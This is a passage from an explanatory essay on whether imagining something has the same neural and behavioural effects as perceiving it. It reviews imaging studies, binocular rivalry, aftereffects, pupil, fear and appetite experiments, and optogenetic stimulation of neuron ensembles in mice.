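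Another result shows more directly that the copy was incomplete. Using only a small number of neurons from the ventral temporal cortex, a program the researchers trained could tell whether a patient was seeing or imagining an object. In terms of the rabbit, imagining had moved *o* towards the value a fox would cause but did not match it exactly. A downstream process that took its input from enough of these neurons could respond differently to an imagined object than to a real one. Some processes might use only the part of the state that seeing and imagining share, and these would have no basis for responding differently. The experiment does not show which processes are of which kind, because the patients only had to look and imagine, and it did not measure fear, decisions or any other response that the object itself would have caused.

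### Why imagined details are coarse

Imagery is usually less detailed than sight. To explain this, *Human brain activity during mental imagery exhibits signatures of inference* (Breedlove, St-Yves and colleagues, 2018) starts from the theory that the brain contains a *generative model*, which can produce the sensory effects of a given cause. In perception, the brain uses the model to work out what is causing the signals from the eyes. In imagery, it starts with a remembered or predicted cause, such as a dog, and works out what seeing it would be like.

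High-level areas have already discarded information. A neuron's *receptive field* is the part of the visual field where a stimulus can make it respond. According to Koenig-Robert and colleagues, receptive fields average about one degree wide in V1, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, and about 30 degrees in the inferior temporal lobe. If a high-level neuron responds in the same way to a dog in many positions, its activity can't specify exactly where the dog's ears should go, so signals that travel back down can activate V1 only in a blurred way. Breedlove and colleagues compare this to an echo, in which low-level areas during imagery behave more like high-level areas do during sight.

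In a study published in *Current Biology* in 2020, Thomas Naselaris's team tested the prediction by having people imagine and then view hundreds of images in different positions while an fMRI scanner recorded their brain activity. During imagery, voxels in low-level areas had larger receptive fields, nearer to the center of gaze, and responded best to coarser patterns of light and dark than during sight. In high-level areas, imagery and sight differed little. *Is What I See, What I Imagine?*, in Neuroscience News, quotes Naselaris as saying that the blurriness people experience in mental images "has some basis in brain activity."

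Minsky would probably have welcomed the asymmetry. But the generative model gives the low levels a larger role than he did, because activity at the top automatically produces some activity lower down, even if it is vague.

### Fewer dimensions, pointing another way

In the preprint *A transformation from vision to imagery in the human brain*, Saha Roy, Breedlove and colleagues (2025) found that imagery and sight produce different patterns of activity in early visual cortex. This contradicts the idea, called "weak vision", that imagery produces the same pattern as sight at a lower strength.

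Their analysis treats each pattern of activity as a point in a space with one coordinate per voxel. A *dimension* of activity is a direction in this space along which the pattern changes from one image to another. In an earlier version of the work, *Do vision and imagery share common principal signal components?* (Saha Roy, Breedlove and colleagues, 2024), eight people viewed and imagined 12 images (bars, crosses, natural scenes and one artwork). The researchers trained a model to predict each voxel's activity during imagery from the activity of all the voxels during sight. They passed the prediction through a limited number of channels, and used the number that worked best as their estimate of how many dimensions imagery had.

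The 2025 preprint, which uses two sets of scans, reports that early visual cortex had about half as many active dimensions during imagery as during sight. These dimensions also pointed in different directions from those used in sight. When the researchers reconstructed visual activity using only the imagery dimensions, they captured just 25 to 50 percent of its variance between images. If imagery were only weak vision, we would not expect this loss, because weakening a pattern does not change its direction.

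Suppose responses to seen images varied along a single direction, and responses to imagined ones varied along another direction at an angle θ to it. The imagery direction would capture a fraction cos²θ of the visual variance, which is half at 45 degrees and a quarter at 60 degrees. The measured loss comes partly from missing dimensions, so it doesn't correspond to any one angle.

Imagery still encoded some of the same features as vision. In the 2024 analysis, the main imagery dimension sorted the images much as the main visual dimension did, with the artificial bars and crosses tending towards one end and the natural images towards the other. The preprint likewise concludes that the imagery dimensions coarsely encode the main visual features. Repeating the analysis with more varied images would help, because 12 images can differ in at most 11 independent ways. Imagery signals are also noisier,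 which could hide weak dimensions.

Because of this change of direction, a downstream process that takes its input from early visual cortex and is tuned to the patterns that sight produces would receive only part of the usual signal from an imagined object, however hard the person concentrated. In the 2024 paper, Saha Roy and colleagues suggest that the misalignment may keep imagery from interfering with sight.

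### Imagining a birthday party

Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a particular image as accurately as possible, but everyday imagination is looser. Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* describes a 2026 *Neuron* study by Nathan Anderson, Rodrigo Braga and colleagues, in which eight people imagined scenarios such as a child's birthday party or a castle on a hill. Each person had eight scanning sessions, and the study collected more than 60 hours of data in all, so the researchers could map each person's brain networks separately instead of averaging across people whose brains differ.

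Brain activity during imagining and perceiving overlapped mainly in high-level association areas, which combine information from several senses, and not in early sensory areas. Imagined speech activated the language network, while imagined scenes activated parts of the default network, which is also involved in remembering the past and thinking about the future. Activity in the association areas increased with how vivid people said their imagery was.

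These results strongly support Minsky in one respect, since people reported vivid scenes and sounds, and the clearest resemblance to perception was in areas that represent whole events. But Braga says the results don't make the sensory cortex irrelevant, and there is a good reason for caution. In the review *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery*, Dijkstra (2024) asks readers to imagine a tree and consider whether its branches stay in the same place from one moment to the next. Early visual cortex is so sensitive to position that a drifting image would produce a different pattern each time, and researchers would struggle to find any consistent relation to perception.

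The findings on imagined letters and imagined birthday parties may be compatible. Senden's participants had practiced holding a fixed shape in a known position, so early visual cortex had something definite to represent and the researchers knew what shape to look for. Someone imagining a party doesn't need to decide where the cake's edges are. The brain may leave the edges out or put them somewhere different each time, and an average over many scans would look much the same in both cases.

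The brain can also represent fine detail outside the early visual areas. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which part of the parietal cortex represented the orientation of an imagined pattern more strongly than V1 did. Orientation is a low-level feature, so an inactive V1 would be weak evidence that a person had imagined something without its sensory details.

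### Do early neurons fire?

Researchers widely agree that visual imagery begins with signals from higher areas and spreads downwards. They disagree about what those signals do when they reach early visual cortex. On one view, imagery is perception in reverse, so imagining a red apple makes the neurons that encode red fire more, as seeing a real apple would. Joel Pearson, who co-wrote *Spiking the Mind*, took roughly this view in his earlier work.

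Dijkstra, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2020) found evidence for the reversal in *Neural dynamics of perceptual inference and its reversal during imagery*. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and can track changes by the millisecond. Twenty-five people saw a face and a house, one after the other, and then imagined whichever one a cue indicated. The researchers trained 19 classifiers to distinguish faces from houses, each on the brain activity at a different moment between 70 and 130 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The early classifiers reflected mostly low-level areas and the later ones high-level areas. During imagery, the patterns from later in perception tended to return first.

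In perception, information about the picture appeared in early visual cortex about 26 milliseconds before it appeared in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level area. In imagery, it appeared in the high-level area first, by about 11 milliseconds. The confidence interval for that lead runs from 0 to 30 milliseconds, so its size is quite uncertain. The reversed order itself was much clearer, and it disappeared when the labels for faces and houses were shuffled. But the study shows only when information reaches each area, and a signal could carry information about a face into early visual cortex without making any neuron there fire more.

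Neurons in the visual cortex fire irregularly even when nothing stimulates them. Koenig-Robert and colleagues propose that, from V1 to about V3, imagery reshapes this spontaneous activity, mostly by quieting neurons that encode something other than the imagined object. They suggest that imagery makes neurons fire well above their resting rate only in higher areas and in areas that respond to motion.

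An example with invented firing rates shows how suppression could produce an image. Suppose four groups of neurons each respond most strongly to lines at a different angle, and a person imagines a vertical line.

| Preferred angle | At rest | Imagery by exciting | Imagery by suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Tilted left | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Horizontal | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Tilted right | 5 | 5 | 2 |

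Whether imagery works by excitation or suppression, the vertical group fires three more spikes per second than the others. A downstream process that compares the groups would therefore get the same result. But a process that responds only when the vertical group fires more than seven spikes per second would respond with excitation and not with suppression. The two mechanisms could therefore cause different as-if responses, even though both represent the same line.

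Part of the case for suppression comes from feedback connections, which outnumber feedforward connections by about two to one in the primate visual system but carry weaker and slower signals. In early areas, these signals mostly adjust how strongly neurons respond to other inputs. The hypothesis would also help explain why imagery is less vivid than sight, because early neurons would never reach the firing rates that a real scene causes.

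Some evidence, however, suggests that feedback can make neurons in early visual areas fire. Neurons in V2, and after a delay in V1, can fire in response to the edges of an illusory shape where no edge exists. In mice, switching off feedback from a higher visual area abolished this response in V1 but left the response to real edges largely unchanged. Feedback has also kept V1 neurons in macaques firing for up to 950 milliseconds after a stimulus had gone. Koenig-Robert and colleagues reply that in each case a real stimulus was nearby or had just started the activity, whereas someone imagining a castle may have no such stimulus. They conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say whether feedback alone can make early neurons fire.

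The evidence is better for higher areas. In one experiment, researchers cut part of the connection between the two halves of macaques' brains so that visual signals could not cross directly. Signals from the prefrontal cortex could still make neurons in a high-level visual area fire, though later and more weakly than a stimulus would. In another, macaques learned to associate a stationary arrow with movement, and the arrow then activated neurons that normally respond to motion.

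### Why fMRI cannot settle it

An fMRI scan can't reliably show whether early visual neurons become more or less active during imagery, because it measures blood oxygen, which is only loosely linked to firing. The signals that arrive at a neuron use energy even when they don't make it fire. When fMRI and neural activity are recorded together, these incoming signals predict the fMRI signal better than firing does. The fMRI signal can even rise while local firing falls, as we would expect if feedback were strongly suppressing V1.

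Decoding a mental image has the same limitation. In the table, the vertical group stands out by the same amount under both mechanisms, so a decoder trained to find the imagined angle could succeed with either. The reconstructed letters and artworks show that early visual cortex carries information about what people imagine, but they can't show whether its neurons fire more during imagery.

Recording individual neurons in V1, V2 and V3 while people imagine could decide between the two hypotheses. If imagery excites early neurons, those that prefer the imagined feature should fire above their resting rate. If it reshapes spontaneous activity, those neurons should stay near their resting rate while others fall below theirs. According to Koenig-Robert and colleagues, no such recordings exist for human imagery. Doctors place electrodes where they suspect seizures begin, which is rarely in early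 visual cortex, and researchers first recorded firing from human V2 and V3 only fairly recently. Animals are easier to record from, but researchers can't ask a macaque to imagine something and confirm that it did.

*Spiking the Mind*, which appeared online on April 13, 2026, also states that nobody had yet recorded neurons firing in human visual areas during imagery. Wadia and colleagues had published such recordings four days earlier. These recordings don't settle the dispute, because they come from a high-level area where both hypotheses predict firing.

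### Imagery after damage to V1

The neurologist Paolo Bartolomeo has argued from patients with damage to early visual cortex that imagery does not need that region. *Modelling perception as a hierarchical competition differentiates imagined, veridical, and hallucinated percepts* (Sulfaro, Robinson and Carlson, 2023) cites several people who reported mental images despite almost complete damage to V1 in both hemispheres. It also cites a 2021 meta-analysis, which Bartolomeo worked on, that found consistent activity during imagery in the left fusiform gyrus but not in early visual cortex. The fusiform gyrus is part of the ventral temporal cortex, the region that Wadia and colleagues recorded from.

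If imagery can survive without V1, then any picture V1 forms in healthy people is not essential to every kind of imagery. Such survival is probably the strongest evidence against treating V1 as the screen where the mind displays its images. It fits Minsky's account well, since a patient who can no longer form the low-level representation can apparently still form the high-level one.

The cases have weaknesses. Almost complete damage leaves some tissue, and a brain may reorganize itself after an injury. Most importantly, the claim that imagery survived depends heavily on patients' reports. Sulfaro and colleagues point out that, with very little low-level activity, a person could activate the processes that recognize an object and feel that they had seen it, without being able to reconstruct its details. A patient in that position would sincerely report an image. Minsky would call that a simulus,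 but Kosslyn could fairly object that the patient had lost the picture and only felt that they had one.

Kosslyn found that disrupting V1 with magnetic pulses made imagery worse, which seems to suggest the opposite. But the two results may concern different tasks. His participants imagined stripes, which are little more than low-level features, whereas recalling a friend's face or a familiar building may depend more on higher areas. *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery* (2026) likewise predicts that damage to ventral areas, which are higher in the visual system, can make imagined objects less vivid or less accurate. The pulses could also have sent disruptive signals to areas connected to V1, and those signals might impair imagery more than having no V1 signals at all.

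### Competing with the eyes

People usually imagine one thing while their eyes see another. Sulfaro and colleagues think this competition could explain much of the difference between imagery and sight. They built a simple computer model of the visual system with five layers, from a retina at the bottom (layer 0) to abstract thought at the top (layer 4), with information flowing both up and down. They fixed the retina on a picture of a camel and the top layer on a picture of a hat, then let the three layers in between settle.

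Each of these layers repeatedly takes a weighted average of its own state, the state below and the state above. Once the model has settled, the share of the hat in layer *l* follows the rule

hₗ = (F × hₗ₋₁ + B × hₗ₊₁) / (F + B)

where *F* is the strength of feedforward signals, *B* is the strength of feedback, and the hat's share is 0 at the retina and 1 at the top. Working this out for different strengths gives the following percentages of hat.

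| Layer | Feedforward twice as strong | Equal strength | Feedback twice as strong | Eyes disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (thought) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 47 | 75 | 93 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 | 7 | 25 | 53 | 100 |
| 0 (retina) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the two signals are equally strong, the hat dominates near the top and the camel dominates near the bottom. This matches what usually happens when someone imagines a hat while looking at a camel, since they think about the hat but still see the camel. When the researchers disconnected the retina, the hat dominated every layer above it, which they interpret as a hallucination. They also suggest that differences in the balance between feedforward and feedback could explain why some people report no visual images and others extremely vivid ones.

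The model could explain why low-level areas would contribute little to imagery even if feedback can drive them. It also supports the earlier suggestion that a simulus might work better when less sensory input contradicts it. Closing the eyes may not have the full effect, though, because the retina still sends signals in the dark.

This result follows partly from the model's setup, because the researchers fixed the top layer on the hat, which guaranteed that the imagined object would dominate there. A real thought has to compete with whatever the person is looking at, and people do lose their train of thought. The top layer is also a slightly blurred picture of a hat, 208 pixels wide compared with the retina's 256, so it contains far more sensory detail than the summary Minsky had in mind. Averaging and blurring alone also don't obviously explain why Saha Roy and colleagues found imagery dimensions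 pointing in a new direction.

In the model, the effect of a thought can weaken quickly on its way down through the layers. With equal strengths, a downstream process that takes its input from layer 3 receives mostly hat, while one that takes it from layer 1 receives mostly camel. So whether someone responds to the imagined hat as they would to a real one could depend on which layer the response draws on, even when the thought is clear.

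## Does imagining a thing have the effects of perceiving it?

Minsky's claim is about responses, so a more direct test is to ask people to imagine something and then measure how it affects what they see next, how wide their pupils are, how strongly they react to a threat, or how much they eat. Some researchers who have done this also measured the effect of the real thing.

### Tipping the balance between two images

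When each eye is shown a different picture, people usually see only one picture at a time rather than a blend. Psychologists call this *binocular rivalry*, and it is useful here because even a weak influence can determine which picture people see.

In *The Functional Impact of Mental Imagery on Conscious Perception*, Pearson, Clifford and Tong (2008) briefly showed people green vertical stripes in one eye and red horizontal stripes in the other, about once every 11 seconds. When people did nothing in between, they saw the same stripes as the previous time about 80 percent of the time. When they spent the gap imagining the stripes they had not just seen, they saw those stripes much more often at the next showing. In a later experiment, a random cue indicated which stripes to imagine for four seconds, and both sets appeared three seconds later. People saw the stripes they had imagined 74 percent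 of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Looking at faint real stripes for four seconds biased rivalry in the same way as imagining them. When people saw or imagined stripes for 1 to 15 seconds, the bias grew with time, and its strength did not differ reliably between seeing and imagining. The bias also persisted through five seconds of a difficult letter task, so people can't simply have been holding the image in mind until the test.

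The real stripes were faint, with only 40 percent of the brightness of the rival images. Strong stripes tend to have the opposite effect, making the same pattern less likely to win afterwards. So the imagined stripes could stand in for a weak stimulus but not a strong one.

People could have reported what they thought the experimenters wanted. To check for this, Pearson and colleagues sometimes showed a fake rivalry display, and imagery did not bias reports of it. Attention is a more serious alternative explanation, since imagining vertical stripes might just mean attending to verticality. But when people attended to one of two overlapping patterns, the bias reached full strength after one second, whereas the bias from imagery took longer. A bright background also abolished the effect of imagery but not the effect of attention.

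Each of these experiments had only four to seven participants. Researchers have since used the task many times. *Why indecisive trials matter* describes a version in which people detect a probe and don't have to report which image they see.

### Inferring the level from behavior

Pearson and colleagues inferred the level of the representation from how specific the bias was, without recording brain activity. Neurons in V1 respond to lines at particular angles in a small part of the visual field. The bias weakened when the rival images were rotated and disappeared when they were shown in a different place, as it should if imagery left its trace in neurons like these.

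A high-level representation that encoded only "stripes" could not produce this pattern. The imagined stripes must have had an angle and a position, so this effect plausibly needs low-level detail. Where the brain held that detail is still uncertain, because areas outside the early visual cortex, such as the parietal cortex, can also represent the angle of an imagined pattern. The task itself also required detail, since participants had to imagine stripes at a particular angle, whereas Minsky didn't need any particular view of Challenger.

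Another way to infer the level is to look for *adaptation*. Neurons that have been responding strongly become less responsive for a while. After you watch a waterfall, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards, because the neurons that respond to downward motion have adapted. If imagining a waterfall makes the same neurons fire, it should cause them to adapt too.

### An aftereffect of imagined motion

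In *A motion aftereffect from visual imagery of motion*, Winawer, Huk and Boroditsky (2009) asked people to imagine stripes drifting up or down, first for a minute and then for six seconds before each test. In each test, some dots moved together and the rest appeared at random. After imagining upward motion, people were more likely to say that the dots were moving down.

The effect was small. After imagining upward motion, people would have needed about 4.7 percent more of the dots to move upwards for them to look the same as after imagining downward motion. When people watched real moving stripes, the figure was 21 percent. The researchers estimate that real motion had three to four times the effect of motion imagined with closed eyes.

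Eye movements alone can cause an aftereffect, and people might move their eyes to follow imaginary stripes. Winawer and colleagues therefore ran a version in which two sets of stripes moved towards or away from the center at the same time, which the eyes can't follow. They still found an aftereffect. They also found one when people's eyes were closed, so attention to something on the screen can't explain it.

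Expectations are harder to rule out. Of 17 participants who had never heard of the motion aftereffect, eight guessed its direction correctly and eight guessed the opposite, yet as a group they showed about as large an effect as those who had heard of it. But people can also lean towards one answer without having a theory about the experiment. In *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity*, Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues (2011) asked three observers to judge whether the middle of three dots was too high or too low, and to favor one answer whenever they were unsure. The point at which the observers switched answers moved and their judgments became no less precise, just as if their perception had changed. Morgan and colleagues name the imagined-motion result as one that this kind of bias could imitate.

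Asking people how confident they are can help separate the two explanations. If the dots really look different, the display people are least sure about should change along with their decisions. If people just favor one answer when they are unsure, that display should stay the same. *The implied motion aftereffect changes decisions, but not confidence* (Gallagher, Suddendorf and Arnold, 2021) tested this with photographs of things in fast motion. The photographs changed people's decisions but not their confidence, while real motion changed both by similar amounts. Gallagher and colleagues suspect that imagined motion could work like the photographs, but they did not test it.

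The effect Winawer and colleagues found faded from 0.11 units one second after imagining motion to 0.01 units after 13 seconds, where one unit is the amount of motion a person needs to be right 99 percent of the time. This is their best evidence against a response bias, since people wouldn't obviously abandon a bias that quickly. But the difference was only just significant, and only on a one-tailed test. Imagining motion probably changes how people judge real motion, but it's less certain that it changes how the motion looks.

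### When imagery does the opposite of perception

If imagined stripes worked just like faint real ones, both should also have the same effect on a visual system that has already adapted to stripes. *Different Mechanisms for Supporting Mental Imagery and Perceptual Representations* (Pace, Koenig-Robert and Pearson, 2023) tested this by first showing people strong stripes in one direction, which made them less likely to see stripes in that direction during binocular rivalry.

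In one experiment, after people looked at strong stripes, they saw that direction win 43 percent of the time. Adding half a second of faint real stripes in the same direction lowered this by another five percentage points, as we would expect if the faint stripes tired the same neurons further. In a second group, who looked at the strong stripes for longer, the figure was 37 percent. It rose to about 51 percent when this group imagined the same stripes for three seconds afterwards. Imagining cancelled the adaptation instead of adding to it, and the effect was stronger when people rated their images as vivid.

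Pace and colleagues hid stripes in visual noise and asked people which direction the stripes ran. Imagining stripes at right angles to the hidden ones lowered accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points. Imagining stripes in the matching direction did not reliably help. When the noise contained no stripes, people's mistaken reports of stripes did not favor the direction they had imagined, so they probably weren't just guessing that direction.

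On this evidence, imagining vertical stripes weakens the representation of horizontal ones. That could also explain the original rivalry result, since the imagined stripes might have dominated because imagery weakened their rival. A faint real image and an imagined one would then produce the same response by different means, and researchers could only discover this by testing the visual system in another state. But the last of these experiments had only 11 participants, and Pace and colleagues accept that behavior alone can't completely rule out a cause outside the visual cortex.

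The result seems to conflict with the motion aftereffect from imagery, which suggests that imagery does tire neurons. Koenig-Robert and colleagues explain the difference by attributing the effects to different brain areas.

| What people imagined | What happened | Likely location |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, before rivalry | The imagined stripes won more often | V1 |
| Stripes, after adaptation | Imagery reversed the adaptation | Early visual areas, including V1 |
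| Patterns beside a faint target | People detected the target more easily | Probably early visual areas |
| Moving stripes | Real dots seemed to move the other way | MT, an area that responds to motion |
| Tilted lines | Real lines seemed to tilt the other way | Mainly V4, an intermediate area |

Their hypothesis about spontaneous activity would explain both kinds of result, because imagery would tire only the neurons it makes fire, such as those in MT and V4. But most of the locations in the table are guesses based on behavior, so it isn't independent evidence for the theory.

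### Pupils and imaginary light

Bright light narrows the pupils. In 2014, the psychologists Bruno Laeng and Unni Sulutvedt reported that imagining bright light does too. Their participants looked at shapes of different brightness, then imagined them while facing an unchanging gray screen. Their pupils were narrower when they imagined bright shapes than when they imagined dark ones. Imagining a sunny sky or a dark room had similar effects.

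Expectations are a weaker objection here, because the participants could not narrow their pupils at will. Mental effort also widens the pupils. More complicated shapes did widen them, but this effect was independent of brightness.

It is less clear whether the response needs sensory detail. Sebastiaan Mathôt and colleagues found in 2017 that people's pupils were smaller when they read or heard words such as "sun" than when they read or heard words such as "night". The meaning of "sun" might be enough to affect the pupils, or the word might prompt people to imagine brightness. *Why indecisive trials matter* cites a study in which people's imagery scores on the rivalry task predicted how much their pupils changed. This makes a sensory contribution more likely, because the rivalry effect depends on the angle and position of the imagined stripes.

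### Learning not to fear an imagined sound

Emotions are closer to Minsky's own example. *Mental Imagery and Brain Regulation* (Skottnik and Linden, 2019) reports that imagining something can change people's mood about as effectively as other common laboratory methods. Therapists use *imaginal exposure*, in which patients repeatedly imagine what they fear until it frightens them less. This treatment has reduced symptoms of phobias, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder.

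Marianne Reddan, Tor Wager and Daniela Schiller compared imagined with real exposure in a 2018 study. They repeatedly followed a sound with an uncomfortable electric shock until people reacted to the sound as a threat. One group then heard the sound repeatedly without shocks, which normally weakens the reaction (*extinction*). Another group only imagined the sound, and a third imagined pleasant sounds, such as birds and rain. When everyone heard the real sound again, imagined exposure had reduced threat responses in the brain and body about as much as real exposure had.

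This is one of the closest matches between imagining and perceiving, and the researchers tested it with the real sound. However, the three groups had only 68 people in total, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between real and imagined exposure. The absence of a shock was also real in both kinds of exposure, so people in the imagined one had to imagine only the sound.

The sound had little meaning apart from its connection with the shock. People may have needed to imagine its pitch to benefit, or only to think of "the sound that comes before the shock". Activity in the primary auditory cortex helped to predict how well extinction worked, which suggests that sensory detail contributed, although a correlation can't show that the detail was necessary.

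Skottnik and Linden report that mental images provoke stronger emotions than language does, even when researchers match what the two mean. This is further evidence that emotions depend on more than meaning. But two people can understand the same facts and still be in different high-level states. Imagining a dog running at you may activate "I am in danger" much more strongly than reading that a dog is running at someone. The extra emotion could come from that difference instead of from imagined details such as the dog's fur and teeth.

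As in the two-route rabbit, the brain may have a second route to fear of some animals. Skottnik and Linden describe a pathway below the cortex that processes simple signs of snakes and spiders. An imagined spider wouldn't send signals from the eyes along this pathway, so it might lack part of a real spider's effect. Therapy with imagined spiders can still reduce a phobia, perhaps because imagery changes how strongly the amygdala, a region involved in fear, reacts to a real one. Researchers haven't studied this in much depth.

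### Imagining thirty sweets

Carey Morewedge, Young Eun Huh and Joachim Vosgerau reported in 2010 that people can lose some of their appetite for a food by imagining eating it. In one experiment, some people imagined eating 30 M&M's one after another and putting three coins into a laundry machine. Others imagined eating three M&M's and putting in 30 coins, so everyone imagined the same number of actions. When the researchers then offered them a bowl of real M&M's, the people who had imagined eating 30 ate fewer.

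The effect was specific to the food and the action imagined. Imagining sweets did not make people eat less cheese, and imagining moving M&M's into a bowl did not have the same effect as imagining eating them. People who had repeatedly imagined eating a food wanted it less but did not think it tasted worse.

This seems to contradict the everyday experience that thinking about food often makes people hungry, but real food can also either increase or reduce appetite. The first bite of something tends to increase the desire for more, and many bites of the same thing reduce it. A single thought of cheese may work like the first bite, while 30 imagined mouthfuls work more like a meal of cheese. In both cases, people would be responding as if they had eaten the food, and whether they wanted more or less of it would depend on how long they imagined eating.

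Later findings are somewhat mixed. In 2014, Benjamin Missbach and colleagues found that imagined eating reduced how much people ate only if they had not just used up their self-control on another task. The idea that self-control runs out this way has replicated poorly, so this condition may not be reliable. In online experiments published in 2023, Tjark Andersen and colleagues found that people who saw a picture of an M&M and imagined eating it 30 times wanted fewer M&M's than people who did so three times. The experiments measured how many M&M's people said they wanted, which is easier to influence than how many they eat.

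The effects of imagined eating plausibly depend on imagining taste and texture, but the thought "I am eating another M&M" might be enough if the brain keeps track of the repetitions. Comparing 30 imagined sweets with three couldn't distinguish these explanations, because imagining more sweets adds both sensory detail and repetitions of the thought. Researchers would have to hold the number constant and vary how much flavor people imagined. Even a perfectly imagined meal would leave the stomach empty, so it could reproduce only some of the effects of eating.

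### Getting to like someone by imagining them

Sensory detail may matter less if a response depends mostly on who was there and how pleasant the encounter was. In 2025, Aroma Dabas, Rasmus Bruckner, Heidrun Schultz and Roland Benoit asked whether people can learn to like an acquaintance from imagined meetings. Participants imagined interacting with people they knew in various situations, some of them unexpectedly pleasant, and came to prefer the people they had imagined in the more pleasant ones.

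The researchers explain this with a *prediction error*, the difference between how good an experience is and how good a person expected it to be. In the simplest form of this kind of learning, the new value of an acquaintance is

V′ = V + α(r − V)

where *V* is the old value, *r* is how rewarding the meeting was, and α sets how quickly the person learns. Suppose someone values a colleague at 0.4 and imagines a very enjoyable day at the beach with them, worth 0.9. If α is 0.2, the colleague's value rises to 0.5. A second day at the beach would raise it by only 0.08, because a good time with this colleague is now less surprising.

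A model that learned from prediction errors explained people's changing preferences best. Activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from real rewards, tracked these errors. These results make it less likely that people reported greater liking only because they had guessed the study's purpose. They also suggest that people learn from imagined and real experiences through some of the same mechanisms.

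The equation has no term for faces, voices or the color of the sea. Once the brain has represented the colleague and worked out how good the day was, a very vague scene could change the colleague's value as much as a detailed one. But people might need some of the detail to work out *r*, because they may not know how much they would enjoy the beach until they imagine being there. A real day at the beach could also go badly, which would lower the colleague's value. In an imagined day, the colleague's behavior is made up by the person imagining it, so people can come to like someone more without learning anything about them.

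## Can stimulating neurons make an animal or a person respond to something absent?

An experimenter can find the neurons that respond to a stimulus, remove the stimulus, make the same neurons fire, and watch what the animal does. This is fairly close to setting a representation inside the rabbit to the value a fox would have caused. Stimulating neurons directly also avoids some of the uncertainty in studies of imagination, where researchers can't choose which neurons become active. They have to infer afterwards which levels of the brain took part, often from indirect signs such as a bias in binocular rivalry or a change in blood oxygen.

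### Making chosen neurons fire

In the older method, *electrical microstimulation*, a researcher lowers a very thin electrode into the brain and passes a small current through it, which makes neurons near the tip fire. The current can't target one kind of neuron, so the method works best where neighboring neurons respond to similar things, as they often do in monkeys. In the visual cortex of a mouse, neurons that respond most strongly to different angles sit side by side, a layout that *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* compares to salt and pepper. A current there would activate neurons for many angles at once.

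*Optogenetics* uses light to make neurons fire. Researchers insert a gene, often with a virus, that makes neurons produce a light-sensitive protein. When light reaches the protein, charged particles flow into the cell and it fires. An ordinary lamp would activate every neuron with the protein, but *holographic* optogenetics shapes an infrared laser beam into a three-dimensional pattern of tiny spots, each aimed at one neuron. A second gene makes neurons glow when they are active, so researchers can record which neurons respond to a picture and later activate just those. Carrillo-Reid and Yuste (2020), in *Playing the piano with the cortex*, call these "piano" experiments.

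### Stripes that were not there

Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, used this method in mouse V1. They had searched the genes of more than 600 marine microbes for a more sensitive protein, and the one they found let them activate dozens of chosen neurons within a few milliseconds.

The researchers trained seven mice to lick a spout for water when they saw drifting vertical stripes, and to hold back when they saw horizontal ones. If a mouse licked at the wrong time, it got a puff of air. In each mouse, the researchers then looked for neurons that responded more strongly to either vertical or horizontal stripes. An *ensemble* is a group of neurons that tend to fire together in response to a particular stimulus, and each ensemble here contained about 40 neurons.

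When the researchers first stimulated these ensembles without showing any stripes, only one of the seven mice responded correctly. For the other six, the researchers then spent several sessions stimulating the matching neurons while showing very faint stripes. After that, all six could do the task with stimulation alone. They licked when the laser activated the vertical ensemble and mostly held back when it activated the horizontal one. In 112 later sessions, five of the mice were right 89 percent of the time with stimulation and 91 percent with real stripes.

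Stimulating about 20 neurons was enough to bring performance close to its maximum. The two most sensitive mice could distinguish between groups of two neurons each in layer 5, one of the deeper layers of the cortex. No mouse reliably detected a difference when the researchers stimulated single neurons.

Marshel and colleagues also checked how the rest of the network responded. They trained a program to tell vertical from horizontal stripes using only the activity that real stripes caused in neurons the laser never targeted, leaving out any close enough to a target to have caught stray light. The same program could tell which ensemble they were stimulating, so the stimulation had spread through the surrounding neurons in much the same pattern as a response to real stripes.

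In trained mice, the surrounding neurons responded more strongly to the laser than to the stripes, so the laser did not copy the effect of the stripes exactly. This resembles the case of the rabbit whose high-level representation an experimenter forced past its usual value. The mice gave the right response, but it came partly from stronger neural activity than the stripes would have caused.

In *Stanford team stimulates neurons to induce particular perceptions in mice's minds*, Karl Deisseroth, who led the research, asks why mice aren't hallucinating all the time if stimulating 20 neurons can make them respond to stripes. A mouse's brain has millions of neurons, and many fire by chance. The team's mathematical model suggests an answer. In a group of *N* neurons that prefer the same angle, stimulating a number proportional to √N can produce a response in a number proportional to *N*. A group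 a hundred times larger would need only ten times as many stimulated neurons. The group can still stay quiet most of the time because few of its neurons fire together by chance.

### From two neurons to a whole ensemble

The spread of activity from a few neurons to many is called *pattern completion*. It resembles remembering the rest of a familiar song after hearing the first notes. *Identifying properties of pattern completion neurons in a computational model* suggests that the process may help animals recognize partly hidden objects.

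The usual explanation is that neurons strengthen their connections when they fire together. Suppose an ensemble has ten neurons, and two of them, A and B, have strong connections to the other eight. Each of the eight fires only if it receives signals from at least two neurons at once. Stimulating A and B together activates the whole ensemble, but stimulating A alone activates none of the other neurons. Stimulating two of the eight also fails to activate the rest, because those two have no strong connections to the others. So the effect depends on which neurons are stimulated as well as how many.

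Experimenters can also create new ensembles. In *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues (2016) repeatedly stimulated groups of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. The neurons later fired together spontaneously, and stimulating just one of them sometimes reactivated the group. The ensembles persisted across consecutive days.

In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (2019), Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues tested whether pattern completion could affect behavior. Their mice also learned to lick for one direction of stripes (the "Go" stimulus) and not for the other. The researchers used a statistical model to find neurons that seemed to have an unusually strong influence on the rest of the Go ensemble, like A and B in the example. They measured performance as the percentage of Go trials on which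 a mouse licked, minus the percentage of No-Go trials on which it licked.

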